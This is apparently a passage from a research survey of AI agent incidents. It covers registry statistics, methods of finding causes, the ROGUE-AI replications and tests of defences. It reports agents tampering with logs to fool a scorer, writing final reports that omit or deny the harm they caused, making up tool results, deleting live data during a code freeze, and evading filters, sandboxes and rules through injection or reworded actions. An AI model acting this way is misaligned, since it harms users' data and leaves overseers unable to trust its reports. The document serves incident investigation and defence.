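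A few publishers strongly influence the registry's results. Kumar and colleagues tested this on the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 81 of which (24 per cent) involve realised harm. The largest source, an independent research site, supplied 75 records, none of which involve realised harm. Leaving it out raises the share of records with realised harm to 31 per cent. The ten largest sources together supplied just over half of the records but only 14 of the 81 with realised harm, and leaving out all ten raises the share to 40 per cent.

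The usual margin of error calculation treats every record as independent and gives a range of 20 to 29 per cent. When Kumar and colleagues instead resampled all the records from a source together, the range widened to 15 to 38 per cent. Even the wider range describes only uncertainty within this collection and does not estimate the risk of using an agent.

The counts also depend on the compilers' judgement. Kumar and colleagues marked the system's role as debatable in 113 records. The share of records with realised harm could be from 27 to 42 per cent, depending on how they resolved those cases. That share covers all records in which a system acted, including machines without a generative model. The compilers also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which gives it an interest in what the registry shows.

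### Autonomy and harm in the registry

The registry's autonomy figures are especially easy to misread. Kumar and colleagues label each record by how independently the system acted in the event. The table covers the same 336 records.

| | Assistant | Approval required | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 83 | 25 | 169 | 59 |
| Share with realised harm | 8% | 8% | 24% | 54% |
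| Share that are disclosures or demonstrations | 92% | 92% | 69% | 44% |
| Failures without an attacker that caused harm | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |

Kumar and colleagues warn against reading the second row as evidence that requiring approval cuts harm from 54 to 8 per cent. Almost all the records for assistants and for systems that require approval are disclosures or demonstrations, which rarely involve harm at any level of autonomy. Most records for fully autonomous systems are attacks in the wild or accidents, which usually involve harm.

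To check how much this matters, Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full registry as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of records. The shares were then 42 per cent for assistants, 41 for systems that require approval, 34 for semi-autonomous systems and 45 for fully autonomous ones. The steep rise disappears, although some of the groups are too small for these figures to be reliable.

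Approval prompts may still prevent a lot of harm. When a user rejects a dangerous command, it does not run, so there is rarely an incident to report. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information on how any safeguard performed.

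## How the cause of an incident is established

Most catalogue entries repeat a cause that a victim, a vendor or a journalist named. Checking that cause requires either the records of the original session or a way to reproduce the incident. Wang and colleagues rebuild reported incidents from scratch because outsiders seldom have the records, which are usually held by the company that ran the agent.

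### Preserving the evidence

An investigator first copies anything that may disappear: the session log, the agent's settings and permissions, and the files or accounts it changed. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both let approved customers have nothing stored. Damage can go unnoticed for longer than that. Among the incidents where Zhong and colleagues could tell when users noticed the harm, users noticed only later in 10 per cent and remained unaware in 8 per cent. A log on the user's own disk has no such time limit, but it can be lost if the agent wipes the entire drive, as some in their collection did.

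Evidence from outside sources is harder to preserve. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that a web page that misled an agent may have changed or vanished by the time anyone looks. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends logging where each retrieved document came from, how recent it was, and a hash of the passage the model received. A hash can show that the page has since changed, but the investigator needs the stored text to read the instruction that misled the agent.

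The copies also have to be stored where the agent has no write access. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their efforts to trick the scorer, according to Wijk and colleagues.

### Rebuilding the session

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes the record of a run as what the agent started with, what it did at each step and what it produced. The investigator puts these in order and works out, for each tool call, what was in the context and what the agent was allowed to do.

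A list of the commands an agent ran is not enough to establish the cause of an incident. At DataTalks.Club, it would show that the agent ran Terraform's destroy command, but not that the state file by then listed the live platform. At PocketOS, the agent's log would show the call that deleted the volume, but the investigator would have to ask Railway which actions the token allowed.

Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for identifying possible causes from such a record. They borrow from accident investigation in aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators look for a chain of causes instead of a single one. The table applies their three kinds of factor to EchoLeak, the data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot by email.

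| Kind of factor | What it covers | In EchoLeak | Records that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System** | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, the harness | Copilot's filters caught neither the hostile email nor the leak | Harness logs, system documentation, logs of changes between versions |
| **Contextual** | The task, the tools and the available information | The attacker's email was in a mailbox that Copilot could read | The user's prompt, outside content, tool versions, permissions and errors |
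| **Cognitive error** | A failure to notice, understand, decide or act properly | Copilot mistook the attacker's text for a trusted request, or recognised it and complied anyway | The model's written reasoning, its answers and its actions |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to mean a visible fault in the agent's behaviour, without claiming that the agent thinks as a person does. The model's reasoning and actions can also help to identify system and contextual factors. For instance, they may show the point where a planted instruction diverted the agent.

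The public record on EchoLeak is not enough to determine which cognitive error occurred. Ezell and colleagues write that investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning, and Microsoft's documentation of its defences and the later fix. They recommend that a published incident report give the exact model and system version, basic facts about the tools, and a redacted log. Developers should keep the full logs and be ready to share them with investigators on request. An investigator may also need access to the same model version and harness to rerun an incident. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

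The framework produces hypotheses and identifies records that could test them, but it does not test them, and its categories can overlap. It also has no obvious place for an organisation's response to warnings, which mattered a great deal at OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends covering this too, because aviation investigators almost always study the organisational decisions behind a technical failure.

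### Ruling out other explanations

Even a detailed log may not show the cause of an incident. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-Researcher, an agent that researches a question and writes a report, produced a report containing false information. Using the logs, an analyst could rule out that the model had made the information up or that it came from manipulated web pages. That left a poisoned knowledge base (the store of documents that the agent searches) as the suspected cause.

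But the logs recorded only the agent's general steps and not the function calls that carried them out, so the analyst couldn't tell which call had brought in the poisoned text. An analysis of the source code then produced 1,895 candidates, and the analyst had no tool to narrow them down.

Investigators increasingly give long logs to a language model. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) warns that models tend to settle on a plausible failure before examining the rest of the evidence. Without a model, however, the logs may not be read at all. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Wijk and colleagues as judging that a manual analysis of the Hugging Face transcripts in the time available would have been "completely infeasible". The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that Wijk called the AI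 analysis "very credulous". A model's diagnosis is therefore better treated as a lead to check.

Investigators can check a proposed cause by replaying the run with a correction. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) ask a model to name the step where a failed run could still have been saved and to supply one replacement action. Their program restores the exact state before that step, substitutes the new action, and lets the original agent continue, five times in all. It also restarts the agent five times with its original action, because an agent sometimes recovers on a second try. If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the correction and one of five without it, the diagnosis scores 80 − 20 = 60 points.

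Thirteen models tried to repair 62 failed runs. The best averaged 51.3 points, and there were five runs that none of them could repair. When Canale and Soulis forced a strong model to correct the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points, so investigators often need to look earlier than the final command. But a correction that works doesn't necessarily reveal the original cause, just as a supervisor's phone call might prevent an accident that began with a worn part.

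The tasks came from a simulated retailer whose state a program can restore exactly. An investigator can rarely restore a live mailbox or a company's cloud account that precisely.

### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

Asking the agent what it did is the easiest way to investigate, but it is unreliable because the agent may omit or deny the harm. In Wang and colleagues' reruns, the agent's final message did so in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna.

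These accounts are not necessarily lies, since an agent can't report that its tests wiped live data if it never learned that they had. *MCAIR* (2026) defines a false report of completion as a mismatch between the final report and the record of what the agent did, and does not treat the mismatch as evidence of intentional deception. This definition suits investigators because they can check for a mismatch without knowing why it arose.

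*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that when a tool failed, agents stated a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on their instructions. This happened mostly when the tool's response did not indicate the failure. Agents that were told of the failure reported it honestly. An investigator who finds an invented result should therefore check what the tool returned before blaming the model.

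The honesty of agents' reports also varies between models. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined final reports from runs in which the agent had broken a rule. Gemma 4 26B claimed to have complied in 12 of 20 of those runs and Muse Glimmer 30B in 12 of 19, while Qwen 3.8 27B never did so in 10 runs. Ten runs are too few to show that Qwen's reports are always reliable.

The model's written reasoning is more useful than its final message because the model writes it before acting, so it may reveal a plan early. Ezell and colleagues caution that this reasoning does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Wang and colleagues look for causes by changing one thing and running the agent again, and their programs inspect the final state of the files, databases and mailboxes. They do not use the written reasoning or the final message as evidence of a cause.

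### Rebuilding an incident with and without its hazard

ROGUE-AI treats an incident report as a causal claim: an agent with task T, in an environment that contains hazard H, took an action that caused harm h. AI agents build two offline copies of the environment from the report. The incident condition contains the hazard, and the matched control lacks only the hazard. A model M then does the task repeatedly in both. Wang and colleagues define the effect of the hazard as

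τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(not H)]

The first term is the probability of harm when the experimenter puts the hazard in place, and the second is the probability when the experimenter removes it. The "do" means that the experimenter sets whether the hazard is present, instead of comparing projects that happen to have it with projects that do not. Teams that share one database between testing and customers may also be less careful in other ways, and such a comparison would mix the effect of the shared database with the effect of that carelessness.

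In the Replit rebuild, the agent works on a demo application during a code freeze, and a user reports that the search for executives is broken. According to the project's README, testing and the live site share a database. The test suite recreates the table of executives each time it runs, so an agent that runs the tests to check its fix deletes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests create their tables in a temporary database.

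Wang and colleagues require five things of a rebuild:

- **The harm is possible with the hazard.** A scripted reckless agent must be able to wipe the records.
- **The harm is impossible without it.** The same reckless agent must leave the records intact in the control.
- **The copies differ only in the hazard.** A program compares their files, tools and prompts.
- **Ordinary work leads to the hazard.** Running the tests after a fix is a normal step.
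- **The rebuild stays faithful to the report.** The builder may not add a rule, a prohibition, pressure or a hint that the report lacks.

Models wiped the live records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions, so the estimated effect, pooled over the models, is about 50 percentage points. The effect differs greatly between models. GPT-5.6-luna did no damage in 60 repeated incident sessions, so its estimated effect is zero, though that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent.

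The control was almost certain to show no harm, because the second requirement rules out this harm there by design. It mainly confirms that a separate database prevents the loss and that nothing else in the rebuild triggers the check for harm. The main finding is how often a model runs the tests despite the freeze, and it comes from the incident sessions.

The rebuild also differs from the incident in that the deletion happens in a test suite, whereas Lemkin's agent ran destructive database commands. The rebuild supports the claim that sharing the database was dangerous, but it can't confirm exactly how his data was lost.

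### How often models repeated the harm

Wang and colleagues made 108 such replications of 96 incidents and ran five models three times in each condition. The models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 per cent of incident sessions and in at most 1 per cent of control sessions. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 incident sessions and 1 of 549 control sessions. The table gives the rates in the incident condition.

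| Model | All 108 | No attacker (48) | Untrusted text (43) | Malicious component (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 20% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 26% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 31% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 29% | 28% | 67% |

Every model did more harm without an attacker than when it read untrusted text, though the difference for DeepSeek is negligible. Attacks through malicious components caused by far the most harm, however, because the agent installs the components at the user's request and then follows their setup steps. Some of these components do harm as soon as the agent calls them, whatever the model decides.

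Three runs per condition can mislead, so Wang and colleagues repeated 15 replications 30 times each with GPT-5.6-luna. Harm occurred again in every replication that had originally produced it and did not occur in any of the others. The repeats mainly made the harm rates more precise. In one replication, where an agent edits a wiki without approval, harm occurred in 1 of the 3 original runs and in 12 of the 30 repeats.

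Differences between replications explain 75 per cent of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models explain 2 per cent. In these incidents, the environment and task therefore mattered far more than which of the five models the agent used. The 2 per cent would probably be higher with a wider range of models, because older or weaker models repeated 23 incidents that none of the five did. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12 per cent of incident sessions on the 63 replications it could complete, compared with 15 to 35 per cent for the five on the same set. Even among the five, results differed on 39 of the 108 replications, so the choice of model did matter in those.

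A replication can also isolate one step of a long incident. For the Hugging Face case, Wang and colleagues put 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in separate containers and sent half of them a note saying that their decryption key had gone to another agent by mistake. A line in the configuration listed a shared message board, and 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests on it. When the same line listed a read-only mirror instead, none of the 70 agents posted on the board, although it was still running.

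This supports the idea that a blocked task and a visible channel are enough to start agents coordinating. However, no agent that held a key opened the board, and the result does not explain the intrusion, which depended on flaws that an offline test can't reproduce.

### Why the agents took the harmful step

To find out why the agents did damage, Wang and colleagues cut 208 harmful sessions at the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again, five times with the context unchanged and five times with each of several edits made on its own. An edit counted as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm, as judged by a statistical test, and a neutral note of the same length did not. A session can appear in several of the table's first seven rows.

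| Result of rerunning the harmful step | Sessions (of 208) |
|---|---|
| Removing the task's request for the step, or its pressure, reduced harm | 63 |
| A warning reduced harm, whether placed early or just before the step | 53 |
| Repeating the rule in the user's message reduced harm | 32 |
| Removing text from a third party who was not an attacker reduced harm | 21 |
| Only an early warning reduced harm | 19 |
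| Removing an attacker's text reduced harm | 13 |
| Only a warning just before the step reduced harm | 6 |
| No edit reduced harm, and the model nearly always repeated the step | 42 |
| The model rarely repeated the step | 14 |

In 118 sessions, at least one edit revealed a cause. In 94 of these, the task had asked for the harmful step, the agent had not seen the hazard, or both. Training a model to refuse hostile text would not address either cause.

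Another 42 sessions are more worrying because the model took the step again despite a warning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounts for 22 of them and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 15. The count of 42 may be somewhat too high, because with only five tries on each side, the statistical test counts an edit as reducing harm only if harm falls from five in five to none. A drop to one would not have counted. This strict threshold may also explain some of the 34 sessions that fit none of the rows.

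The transcripts suggest that agents often fail to recognise a hazard even when the evidence is in their context. GPT-5.6-sol, acting as a judge, read 164 harmful sessions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, a tool's output had shown the hazard before the harm. The agent's own text did not name the hazard in any of the 164 sessions, so an investigator would not have found a warning there.

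### Naming the hazard and its consequence

Wang and colleagues also changed one element of the environment and reran whole sessions. They used replications that each model had failed at least twice in three runs, so the rates below are much higher than the overall rates.

| Change | Harm, range over the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
| A safe way to do the task exists, but the task does not mention it | 67–100% |
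| The rule repeated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| A note that states the hazard | 58–82% |
| A safe way exists, and the task names it | 17–60% |
| A note that states the hazard and its consequence | 1 in 40 sessions to 62% |

In the Replit rebuild, the most effective note told the agent that the tests drop the production database. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, notes of this kind reduced harm to 1 of 40 sessions, while notes that only stated the hazard left harm at 58 per cent. The comparison with a neutral note shows that the interruption itself did not cause the improvement. Not every replication has a rule or a safe alternative, so some rows cover different replications, and small differences between rows mean little.

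Wang and colleagues could write these warnings because they already knew each hazard. A tool can give such a warning only if it can detect the hazard. A test runner, for example, could compare its database address with a list of live ones. It might be better for the runner to refuse to start than to warn, since some models continued despite the warning.

### Reruns of public injection exploits

Twelve of the replications rebuild prompt-injection exploits that researchers had demonstrated on shipped products, including EchoLeak and the leak through GitHub's MCP server. These twelve caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions across the five models.

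This result suggests that current models resist many published exploits, but it overstates their safety. The planted text reached the model in only 108 of the 166 sessions with usable logs, so the other 58 didn't test the model's resistance. Some reports also left out a product feature that the attack needed, such as an interface that loads images in the agent's reply.

When Wang and colleagues restored such details and reran eight of the exploits, the five models each reproduced between zero and four. The older GPT-4.1-mini reproduced five. All eight were fixed attacks, so the test does not cover adaptive ones.

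### Where the replications can go wrong

Wang and colleagues report that they reproduced the harm in 89 per cent of the 108 replications. In the main runs, the five models reproduced it in only 57 (53 per cent). Another 39 succeeded later, 23 with older or weaker models and 16 after changes such as allowing more turns or supplying a missing product detail. The controls received the same changes, so these results still test the named cause. Most reports therefore describe something a model can do, though the share that current models still reproduce is closer to 53 per cent.

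Twelve replications never reproduced the reported incident, but this doesn't show that the original reports were false. Seven involve destructive actions or cloud operations, for which the reports give the harmful command but little of the session that led to it. Grigorev's case shows how much the earlier session can matter, since his loss depended on a change of computer, an aborted command and a restored file. In the other five, no model took the reported step. These include EchoLeak and the GitHub leak, where Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the planted requests as attacks and refused.

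In seven replications, no control passed the check that it differed from the incident condition only in the hazard, so something else may have caused part of the measured difference. Wang and colleagues rated five of those seven as supported. In two other supported cases, a malicious mail server copied every message and any email the agent sent counted as harm, so these cases provide little evidence about the model's judgement.

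The result of a replication also depends on its builder's choices. GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the agent, harm occurred at similar rates in the new versions (11 of 30 sessions) and the old ones (11 of 33). But the two versions matched on whether the incident repeated in only 6 of the 11 cases. Averages over many replications are therefore more trustworthy than the result of any single one.

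All of this took place in simulations with synthetic data and a simple harness. Sessions in the main runs lasted at most 26 turns, while Lemkin had worked with his agent for more than 100 hours. To test commercial harnesses, Wang and colleagues ran ten of the destructive replications in Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, with approval prompts off. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, all in the same replication, where the agent copies empty placeholders for files stored in iCloud and then deletes the originals. On these ten replications, the same models did about as much harm in the researchers' own harness, so the simple harness does not seem to have inflated the rates much.

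In the Replit rebuild, both products stopped and asked for permission because of the code freeze. That counts as a session without harm, but the outcome in real use would depend on the user's answer.

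## Tests of preventive defences

In the Replit rebuild, the code freeze protected the records only when the model followed it, whereas a separate database login would protect them even when it did not. Preventive defences can act on the text the model reads, on its tool calls, or at the service that receives those calls. They differ in how much useful work they block and how well they stop an attacker who knows about them.

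### Instructions and labels for the model

The easiest defences to add only change the text in the context. A developer can add a rule to the agent's standing instructions, repeat the user's request after each outside document, or put markers around outside text. Spotlighting alters the untrusted text so that the model can more easily tell where it came from. Some developers also train their models to rank the system prompt above instructions from third parties, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies.

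Wang, Li and colleagues reviewed 41 defences against prompt injection and tested eight of them on GPT-4o-mini, using tasks that required the agent to base its next step on something it had read. The four defences that only changed the prompt kept the running time within 6 per cent of the undefended agent's but hardly reduced how often attacks succeeded. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so newer models may make better use of the same prompt changes.

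Eleven of the 41 defences screen text for injected instructions, and some use a second language model to do it. An attacker can get past this screening by making the instruction look ordinary, as Aim did in EchoLeak. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises against relying on detection alone.

Rules can also fail when nobody is attacking. In ROGUE-AI, Wang and colleagues ran a version of the Hugging Face message board in which the prompt forbade agents to message other workers. Of the 50 agents without a decryption key, 39 posted on the board anyway. The prompt also included a sentence about scoring, absent from the incident reports, that may have put extra pressure on the agents.

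### Filters on command text

A command filter compares each shell command with a list of patterns before the harness runs it. A match can allow the command, block it or send it to the user for approval. Zhong and colleagues compared the filters in six harnesses. Copilot in the VS Code editor has 122 default rules, which take up 5,600 lines of code, and Codex has 120. OpenCode has ten, and Cursor has only the rules that the user writes.

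Longer lists don't solve the problem, because the text of a command does not determine its effect, and many commands can have the same effect. An agent can delete a file with `rm`, `unlink`, an option of the `find` command or a line of Python. If a filter blocks all of these, the agent can write and run a new program that deletes the file.

One command can also have many effects, depending on its arguments, the current folder and the files it reads. In the Replit rebuild, the command `make test` wipes live records in the incident condition but is harmless in the matched control. A filter receives the same text in both cases, so it makes the same decision. Attackers can exploit this ambiguity. Zhong and colleagues describe attacks that used arguments to make an approved command write files or run other code. Shell operators can also attach a second command to one that the filter allows.

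A filter could avoid these problems by allowing only a few commands with predictable effects, but a coding agent has to run tests and builds, which can execute any code in the project. Filters are still useful for catching a dangerous command in its usual form, and an agent that issues one by mistake may well write it that way.

Checking the effect is more reliable. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that does this by applying access rules to each file or folder. A rule that denies access to the user's SSH keys applies equally to a built-in tool, a Python script and a program the agent has just written.

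### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox also limits what a command can do, however the agent words it. Of the six harnesses, Codex and Cursor turn on a sandbox by default, three make it optional, and OpenCode has none.

A sandbox has to allow what the task requires while protecting everything else. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. They also found agents that stayed inside the sandbox but deleted project files or leaked credentials available there. Loosening the restrictions allows more of the blocked work but exposes more files, and restrictions tight enough to protect the project's own files would stop the agent from editing those files.

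The user also has to predict what the agent will need. When an agent starts, Docker and Bubblewrap, two common sandboxing tools, fix which files it can see. Landlock, a Linux feature that Codex and Cursor use, lets a running program tighten its restrictions but never loosen them. If the agent unexpectedly needs another folder, the user generally has to restart it with wider access.

Some harnesses avoid the restart by offering to run a blocked command again outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues tested this with 11 small projects in which an ordinary command, such as a code checker or a clean-up script, also deleted or overwrote files. Codex's sandbox blocked the command in all 11, and Codex asked the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox. The request named the command but not the damage it would do. The researchers counted these runs as neither successes nor failures because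 the outcome depended on the user's answer.

They also used 112 simple file tasks to measure how much the defences hindered ordinary work. Codex completed all of them but averaged 1.8 tool calls per task, compared with 1.0 for Claude Code, because it often had to run a command twice. Gemini's command-line agent refused many requests to use files outside the project. It completed 92 per cent of the tasks inside the project and 55 per cent of those that involved outside paths.

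Network limits can stop stolen data from leaving and keep an agent away from other people's systems, but they depend on what the permitted services will do. The attacks on Copilot and Hugging Face each went through an approved service that forwarded requests elsewhere. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which the search company Perplexity told agents built on twelve models to attack its sandbox, and several got past its network policy.

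Frontier Model Forum describes systems that apply a more selective limit by letting an agent automatically open only web addresses already in a public index. An attacker who hides stolen text in an address creates a new one, which the index would not contain. This blocks one common route for stolen data, but it doesn't prevent leaks through a pull request or an email.

### Credentials that limit the damage

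The service that receives a request checks the credential, so a narrow credential still limits an agent that has escaped its sandbox. It can also prevent harm when no attacker is involved. Wang and colleagues recreated a case in which an OpenAI agent entered Australian government health portals. The five models they tested used the browser's saved sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers offer a logged-out mode that gives the agent a browser without the user's accounts. The agent then can't misuse a saved sign-in, but it also can't do any task that requires signing in.

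A credential broker keeps the key and uses it on the agent's behalf. Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, a broker made by their own company. The agent's code chooses a connector, such as one for GitHub, and sends a request without a key. The broker adds the key only if the request is going to the address registered for that connector.

All 16 checks gave the expected security result. A GitHub request worked even though the key was absent from the environment variables, 12 common file locations and the request visible to the agent's code. The researchers also sent requests to three services that return whatever they receive, and no response contained a key. Without the successful GitHub request, the lack of leaks could have meant only that the agent had no network access.

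A connector for another service failed because the broker put the key in a request header, while the service expected it in the web address. Nothing leaked, but the agent couldn't do its work until someone corrected the configuration. Sixteen checks by the product's maker show that the design can work, but not how it would withstand a determined attacker. For example, the researchers did not test redirected requests or a registered service that an attacker had taken over.

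A broker also does little about excessive permissions, because a misled agent can ask it to delete data without seeing the key. Kenney and colleagues scored several risks from 1 to 25 by their own judgement. They thought a broker would lower the score for keys pasted into prompts from 25 to 4, but the score for over-privileged connectors only from 20 to 15.

Santhanalakshmi Ganesan proposes a stricter design based on passkeys, the cryptographic keys that let people sign in to websites without a password. A separate program would hold the agent's keys in secure hardware. A person would sign a list of permitted services and actions, which would carry an expiry date. The harness would supply each request's destination site, so the model could not misdirect the key. A stolen token would be useless without the hardware key, and a cloud agent's credentials would last for one task.

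This design would protect against the theft of keys from disk, as in the Nx attack, better than a broker that issues ordinary tokens. But nobody has yet built the full system, and its full benefit would depend on services supporting it. An agent could still misuse any service on the permitted list.

Another option is to check every tool call on a separate machine. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that verifies the signature on each user message, ties the agent's tool calls to the most recent verified message, and checks that user's permissions, including rules on file paths and recipients. A stranger can write text that claims to come from the owner, but can't produce the owner's signature.

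In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven tool calls that served the attacker. It also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient, because its rule allows payments only to known recipients and so blocks new suppliers as well as thieves. With spotlighting, two injections succeeded in the same tasks. The gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds to decide, so its main drawbacks were the effort of setting it up and the legitimate work it blocked.

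The gateway can check only the actions sent through it, so the agent's other ways of taking sensitive actions have to be closed off. When Kodathala left the agent's built-in shell, file and web tools on, the model used them for the sensitive action without going through the gateway. The gateway also can't detect that an injected action is unwanted if the current user's own permissions allow it.

### Asking the user

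A harness can stop before a risky action and ask the user to confirm it. This can catch both attacks and accidents, because the user knows what they wanted, but users get too many requests, and the requests often lack the information they need.

In the 112 file tasks, Claude Code asked for approval 0.9 times per task, Copilot 1.3 times and Gemini's agent 2.2 times. Each task involved only one operation, and the test program chose "don't ask again" whenever it could. In longer sessions, people who have to approve many operations tend to stop reading the prompts, which Zhong and colleagues call approval fatigue. Adding a prompt can therefore make the others less effective.

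The wording of the requests makes this worse. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file outside the project, it requested approval for a small shell script with error handling and a check at the end. Codex also offered to stop asking about the same editing command, which would have covered edits to any file. Its longest command in the tests had 330 characters. Shorter commands may be no easier to judge, because a user who approves running a setup script also approves its contents, which the request doesn't show.

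YoloFS instead asks the user about the file or folder that a command tries to use. Claude Code averaged 0.4 requests per task and completed 99 per cent of tasks with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 requests and 98 per cent without it. Codex also averaged 0.4 requests. A question about a path is easier to answer than one about a script, but it can't show that a test suite is about to erase a remote database.

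The Frontier Model Forum considers it impractical to review every output from agents that work in parallel, and warns that passively clicking to approve can create an "illusion of oversight". Santhanalakshmi Ganesan proposes asking users to approve only high-risk actions. Users would see a summary of the exact action on their own device, and their approval would cover that action alone. This should reduce fatigue, but a confirmation still depends on the user understanding what will happen, so this would not have corrected Grigorev's belief that Terraform was about to delete duplicates.

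### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL is a design that keeps untrusted text from determining an agent's actions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, CaMeL turns the user's request into a program in a restricted language similar to Python. An interpreter runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and applies security policies.

Suppose a user asks an email agent to find the latest message from a caterer and send the total to Priya in accounts. An attacker has taken over the caterer's account and added an instruction to forward the user's bank emails to an outside address. CaMeL would handle the task as follows:

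1. **Plan.** A model that sees only the user's request writes the program: fetch the caterer's latest message, extract the total, look up Priya's address and send her the total.
2. **Fetch.** The interpreter gets the message and records that its contents came from the caterer.
3. **Extract.** A model without tools reads the message and returns the total. The planted instruction may influence this value, but it can't add a step to the program.
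4. **Look up.** The interpreter gets Priya's address from the user's contacts and records this source as well.
5. **Check and send.** The policy allows the caterer's figures to go to someone in the user's contacts, so the interpreter sends the email.

The bank emails stay private because no step in the program reads or forwards them. This protection doesn't depend on any model recognising the attack.

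The attacker could still alter the total, and Priya would receive a wrong figure even though the program had followed the plan exactly. The policy can also interfere with legitimate work. If the user had asked the agent to reply to an address given in the message, the recipient would come from an untrusted source. The interpreter would have to refuse or else ask the user, which would bring back the problems of confirmation.

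The design works least well for requests such as "do what the caterer asks". The planning model can't write the steps because they are in a message that it must not read. Coding agents often have the same problem when they follow a project's setup instructions or choose their next step from an error message. Wang, Li and colleagues judge that 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed cannot support such tasks.

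Their tests on GPT-4o-mini did not include CaMeL, but they found similar limits in other defences that act on tool calls. Progent, which applies permission rules, and Melon, which checks whether an action serves the user's task, almost eliminated attacks that made the agent call an unauthorised tool. Neither helped much when the attacker changed a value or condition the agent had to read. The resulting tool call looked legitimate, as the email to Priya would.

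In the same tests, Task Shield, which uses another model to check each action against the user's request, took about three times as long as the undefended agent. Progent was faster than the undefended agent, but only because it refused so much that it completed fewer than 30 per cent of the tasks when nobody was attacking.

### Defences in rebuilt incidents

ROGUE-AI compares defences more broadly because its incidents include accidents and malicious components as well as injections. Wang and colleagues added defences to 62 of their 108 replications, mostly based on the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. For 25 of these, they also wrote an adaptive variant designed to cause the same harm despite the defence. The table combines the sessions of all five models.

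| Kind of defence | Examples | Harm with the defence | Harm in the adaptive variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels | Spotlighting, a rule in the system prompt, a model that monitors actions | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tool calls | Lists of allowed actions, narrow credentials, spending limits | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation | A simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
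| Data-flow tracking | Marking data by source and restricting its use | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

With the defences in place, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 3 of 237 sessions and the other four models in 4 to 7 per cent. The rates without defences were 18 to 33 per cent, but they cover all 108 replications, so comparing the two sets of rates overstates or understates the improvement by an unknown amount. Each kind of defence was also tested on a different set of incidents, so the table can't establish that one kind is better than another. The increases under adaptive variants are still large enough to take seriously.

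The effect of instructions and labels depended on the model. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 21 of the 26 harmful sessions in that row, while GPT-5.6-luna caused none. A company that switches to a cheaper model may therefore weaken this kind of defence even if it keeps the same instructions and labels.

Checks on tool calls lost much of their effect when the variant changed only the form of an action:

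- One check blocked the pages listed in a website's `robots.txt` file, which tells automated programs what not to fetch. The variant put the data on an unlisted page, and GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three sessions.
- Another refused to fill in a saved password on a site that the user had not named. The variant offered a button that reused an existing sign-in, which GPT-5.6-luna pressed in one of three sessions.
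- A third scanned outgoing messages for account balances. The variant asked for the balances in an attached spreadsheet file, which the check did not read.

These checks have the same weakness as command filters, because they recognise a particular form of an action instead of its effect. A narrow credential would be harder to get around by changing the form of the action, but the published totals combine credentials with the other checks.

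In one replication, an MCP server changed one of its tools after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it was tied to a hash of the tool's description, which the harness compared at every call. This is strong evidence for checking descriptions, which places little burden on the user. This check would not have stopped the Postmark imitation, whose description apparently stayed the same when its code began to copy emails.

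The result for confirmation is a best case because the simulated user approved only actions that the task called for, never got tired and faced no adaptive variant of the attack. Each model was also tested in only 27 sessions, so finding no harm is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 12 per cent.

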